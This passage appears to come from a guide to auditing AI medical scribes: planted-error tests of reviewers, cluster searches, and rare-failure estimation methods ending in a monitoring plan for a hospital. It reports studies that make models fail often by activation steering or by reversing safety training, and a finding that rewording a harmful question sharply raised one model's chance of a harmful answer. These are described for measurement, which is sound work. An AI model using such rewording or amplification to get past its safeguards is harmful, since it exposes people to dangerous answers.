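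### Planting errors to test the reviewers

All these designs depend on reviewers recognizing errors. To measure how many they catch, the hospital can plant known errors in copies of notes and mix the copies with the reviewers' ordinary work. The planted errors must never reach a patient's chart.

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 68 to 88 percent. If the same reviewers find 12 real errors in 1,000 notes, the best estimate of the total is 12 / 0.8 = 15 errors. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of about 14 to 18.

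The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of false statements but 60 percent of omissions. If half of the planted errors are omissions, the measured catch rate will be about 78 percent. In Anderson and colleagues' study, omissions made up 76 percent of the scribes' errors, and the same reviewers would catch about 68 percent of errors with that mix. Reviewers may also read more carefully if planted errors are frequent, so a test with one planted error in every ten notes could overstate the catch rate when real errors are rare.

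Planted errors can test an AI reviewer too, and a program can produce thousands of them. But they measure only the catch rate. Measuring the false-flag rate, which matters far more when errors are rare, requires notes that people have judged correct.

Testing the clinicians who sign the drafts is harder. A hospital can't safely plant a wrong dose in a live draft to see whether the clinician notices. It could give clinicians simulated visits instead, though they may be more careful when they know they are being tested. It can also count the scribe's own errors that remain in signed notes, as described earlier.

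### Searching for clusters

An auditor who compares enough templates, clinics and drugs will find some that look bad by chance, as in the earlier example of the 50 templates.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a procedure called JANUS that is meant to guard against this:

1. Before looking at the errors, the auditor lists yes-or-no properties that might explain them, such as "the visit had an interpreter". She also divides the records into a discovery set and a holdout set.
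2. In the discovery set, she compares the error rates of records with and without each property.
3. She shuffles the yes and no labels among the records to create "decoys", fake properties that can be related to the errors only by chance.
4. She keeps the properties whose differences are so large that, judging by the decoys, at most about 10 percent of them should be flukes.
5. She reports a property only if the holdout set shows a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

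The researchers tested JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5, using 160 questions that required finding codes in linked tables. The model got 65 percent of the questions that required three lookups wrong, compared with 7.5 percent of those that required one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed none on samples from two public sets of questions. An exploratory analysis of one of the public sets shows why the checks are needed. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had differences of at least ten points, but only one stood out from the decoys, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the holdout set.

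However, JANUS misses most real patterns of moderate size. The researchers simulated audits of 115 to 160 records with one real pattern. When the error rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern in only 0.4 to 9.7 percent of the simulations. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm the pattern about 80 percent of the time. So if such an audit finds no cluster, the hospital can't conclude that none exists.

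The decoys added nothing in these tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, confirmed the same six patterns with the same 10 percent allowance. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns, the procedure also produced fewer false reports than the decoy method. A hospital could use the standard correction instead of decoys and keep the holdout check.

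Larger samples help, but rare errors require very large ones. To distinguish a 10 percent error rate from a 2 percent rate while testing 20 properties, an auditor needs roughly 520 notes, even if half of them have the property being tested. To distinguish one error in 1,000 from one in 5,000, she would need tens of thousands.

She has a better chance in the high-risk stratum, where errors are more common. Suppose one template produced 50 of her 500 high-risk notes, and those 50 contain ten of the 20 errors. The error rate is 20 percent with the template and about 2 percent without it. If errors were unrelated to the template, at least ten would fall among those 50 notes in fewer than one in 100,000 audits, so the result would be convincing even if she had tested 20 properties.

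No version of this search can find a property that nobody listed. If the errors all come from visits with a noisy air conditioner, and the hospital doesn't log the noise, an auditor has to notice it while listening to the recordings.

### Making rare failures common

Unlike auditors of human work, AI developers can also alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, study the failures, and calculate how rare they are in the original.

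Importance sampling is one way to do this. Suppose the original model writes a certain wrong sentence once in 10,000 outputs, while the altered copy writes it once in ten. Each time the copy writes the sentence, the developer counts it as a thousandth of a failure, because that is the ratio of the two probabilities. In 1,000 outputs from the copy, the sentence appears about 100 times and counts as about 0.1 failures, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

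Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this on five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made the copies unsafe by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Their estimates of how often the models gave harmful answers generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. In a smaller test, the method also worked for invented facts, which matter more for a scribe.

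They also found that small changes in the input could greatly change the failure rate. When another AI model reworded one harmful question without changing its meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. If scribes are similarly sensitive, the failure rate measured on one recording may be a poor predictor of the rate for another visit in which the patient mentions the same allergy in different words.

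Importance sampling fails if the altered copy rarely makes the mistakes that the original makes. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a programming task on which it gave an estimate about 75 times too low. Their own method starts from two versions of a model, from before and after training that was meant to make a failure rarer:

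1. **Amplify.** At each word, the developer compares the probabilities in the two versions and reverses the change that the training made. Pushing further in the same direction, past the untrained version, makes the failure common.
2. **Locate.** The developer looks for a level of amplification at which the failure is common but the rate is still changing steadily. This step uses unlabeled outputs, so nobody has to judge them.
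3. **Estimate.** The developer labels about 1,000 outputs at that level. The share of failures gives the rate there, and the word probabilities in the failed outputs show how quickly the rate falls as the amplification decreases.

Suppose 10 percent of outputs fail at five steps from the trained model, and the rate falls by a factor of six with each step toward it. The trained model's failure rate is then 10 percent divided by 6⁵, about one in 78,000. If the factor were seven, the rate would be about one in 168,000, so a small error in the factor changes the estimate considerably.

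The researchers compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of outputs. ALE was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, and it worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. The worst estimates were five times too high and about eight times too low. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code, which are much simpler than a clinical note.

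A hospital normally can't use ALE, because the method requires the word probabilities of both model versions and an exact definition of the failure. The model's developer has these probabilities, but a vendor that builds its scribe on another company's model may not. A wrong dose is easier to define exactly than a missing symptom whose importance depends on the patient. A hospital can still ask its vendor for estimated rates of specific failures.

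Importance sampling and ALE estimate failure rates on given inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a model receives many more inputs than anyone has tested. For each test question, they measure the probability of a bad answer, which is usually tiny but not zero. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to a larger number of questions.

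They used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. In 86 percent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is much less precise than ALE, but a developer can use it to anticipate failures that didn't occur in any test. Forecasts were too low about a third of the time across all the sample sizes they tried.

The method assumes that future questions will be of the same kind as the test questions. A forecast based on family practice visits would not hold for the thyroid clinic in the earlier example, where most visits involve a dose in micrograms. The hospital would have to test the scribe on recordings from that clinic before introducing it there.

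### A worked plan for a hospital group

Suppose a hospital group signs 100,000 AI-drafted notes a month. As in the first example, one note in 1,000 has a serious error, and 2 percent of the notes contain 80 percent of these errors. The group can review 1,000 notes a month. Each review takes ten minutes because the reviewer compares the note with the recording, so the work adds up to about one full-time job. At least two people should share it so that they can check each other's work.

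| Part of the plan | Human reviews | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk notes, about 13 a day | 400 a month | A betting account reaches $100 |
| Low-risk notes, about 13 a day | 400 a month | Two serious errors in one month |
| Planted errors | 50 a month | Reviewers catch fewer than 70% in a quarter |
| Second readings | 150 a month | Reviewers often disagree |
| New release | 150 extra per release | Two or more serious errors |
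| Test recordings, every night | None unless a check fails | A required fact is missing |

**High-risk notes.** Reviewers should find about 16 serious errors a month in these notes. The group opens a new betting account every Monday, with a tolerated error rate of 4 percent. The higher threshold of $100 limits false alarms to about one every two years. After a new account opens, the alarm takes about 11 days if the error rate rises to 10 percent and about three days if it rises to 20 percent. Every quarter, the group also searches the errors for a shared template, drug, clinic or release, and uses the next quarter's errors as the holdout check.

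**Low-risk notes.** Under normal conditions, reviewers should find about one serious error a year in this stratum. They trace the cause of each one. Two in the same month would happen by chance about once in 25 years, so if that happens, the group treats the scribe as faulty until it finds the cause. The daily reviews would also catch a widespread fault early, as in the earlier example of the omitted allergies.

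The group can combine the two strata into an annual estimate. Each sampled high-risk note represents five notes, and each sampled low-risk note represents 245. If reviewers find 192 high-risk errors and one low-risk error in a year, the estimate is 192 × 5 + 1 × 245 = 1,205, close to the true 1,200. If they find the same high-risk errors but no low-risk error, the estimate is 960.

Even if reviewers found no serious errors in a year's sample from the low-risk stratum, the stratum could contain up to about 730, at 95 percent confidence. This limit assumes that reviewers catch every serious error in the sample. If they catch 80 percent of the planted errors, the limit rises to about 920.

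With 150 planted errors a quarter, the group can measure an 80 percent catch rate among its reviewers to within about six percentage points. Second readings cover every note the first reviewer flagged and a random sample of the notes that reviewer passed. If the catch rate falls below 70 percent, the group retrains its reviewers and adjusts that quarter's estimates.

**New releases.** The group introduces each release first at a few clinics that cover its main specialties, and reviews 150 notes. If 2 percent of the notes have a serious error, the rule in the table will stop the release 80 percent of the time. It will also stop about one in 100 releases that are as good as the old one, but that figure depends on the normal error rate. If one note in 200 usually had a serious error, the rule would stop about one good release in six, and the group would have to allow more errors before stopping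 a release.

When a test recording fails a check, the group runs it again, because the scribe may fail only some of the time. The group also draws a new sample of 150 notes, as it would for a new release.

The plan is weakest against rare errors that the risk score doesn't flag. If such an error occurs in one low-risk note in 10,000, reviewers have a 62 percent chance of not seeing it in a year. The group's contract should therefore require the vendor to estimate the rates of named failures, such as omitted allergies, for every release. The group's 4,800 low-risk reviews a year are too few to confirm a rate of one in 100,000. But if that rate were correct, reviewers would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding even one such failure in a year, so finding one would be evidence against it.
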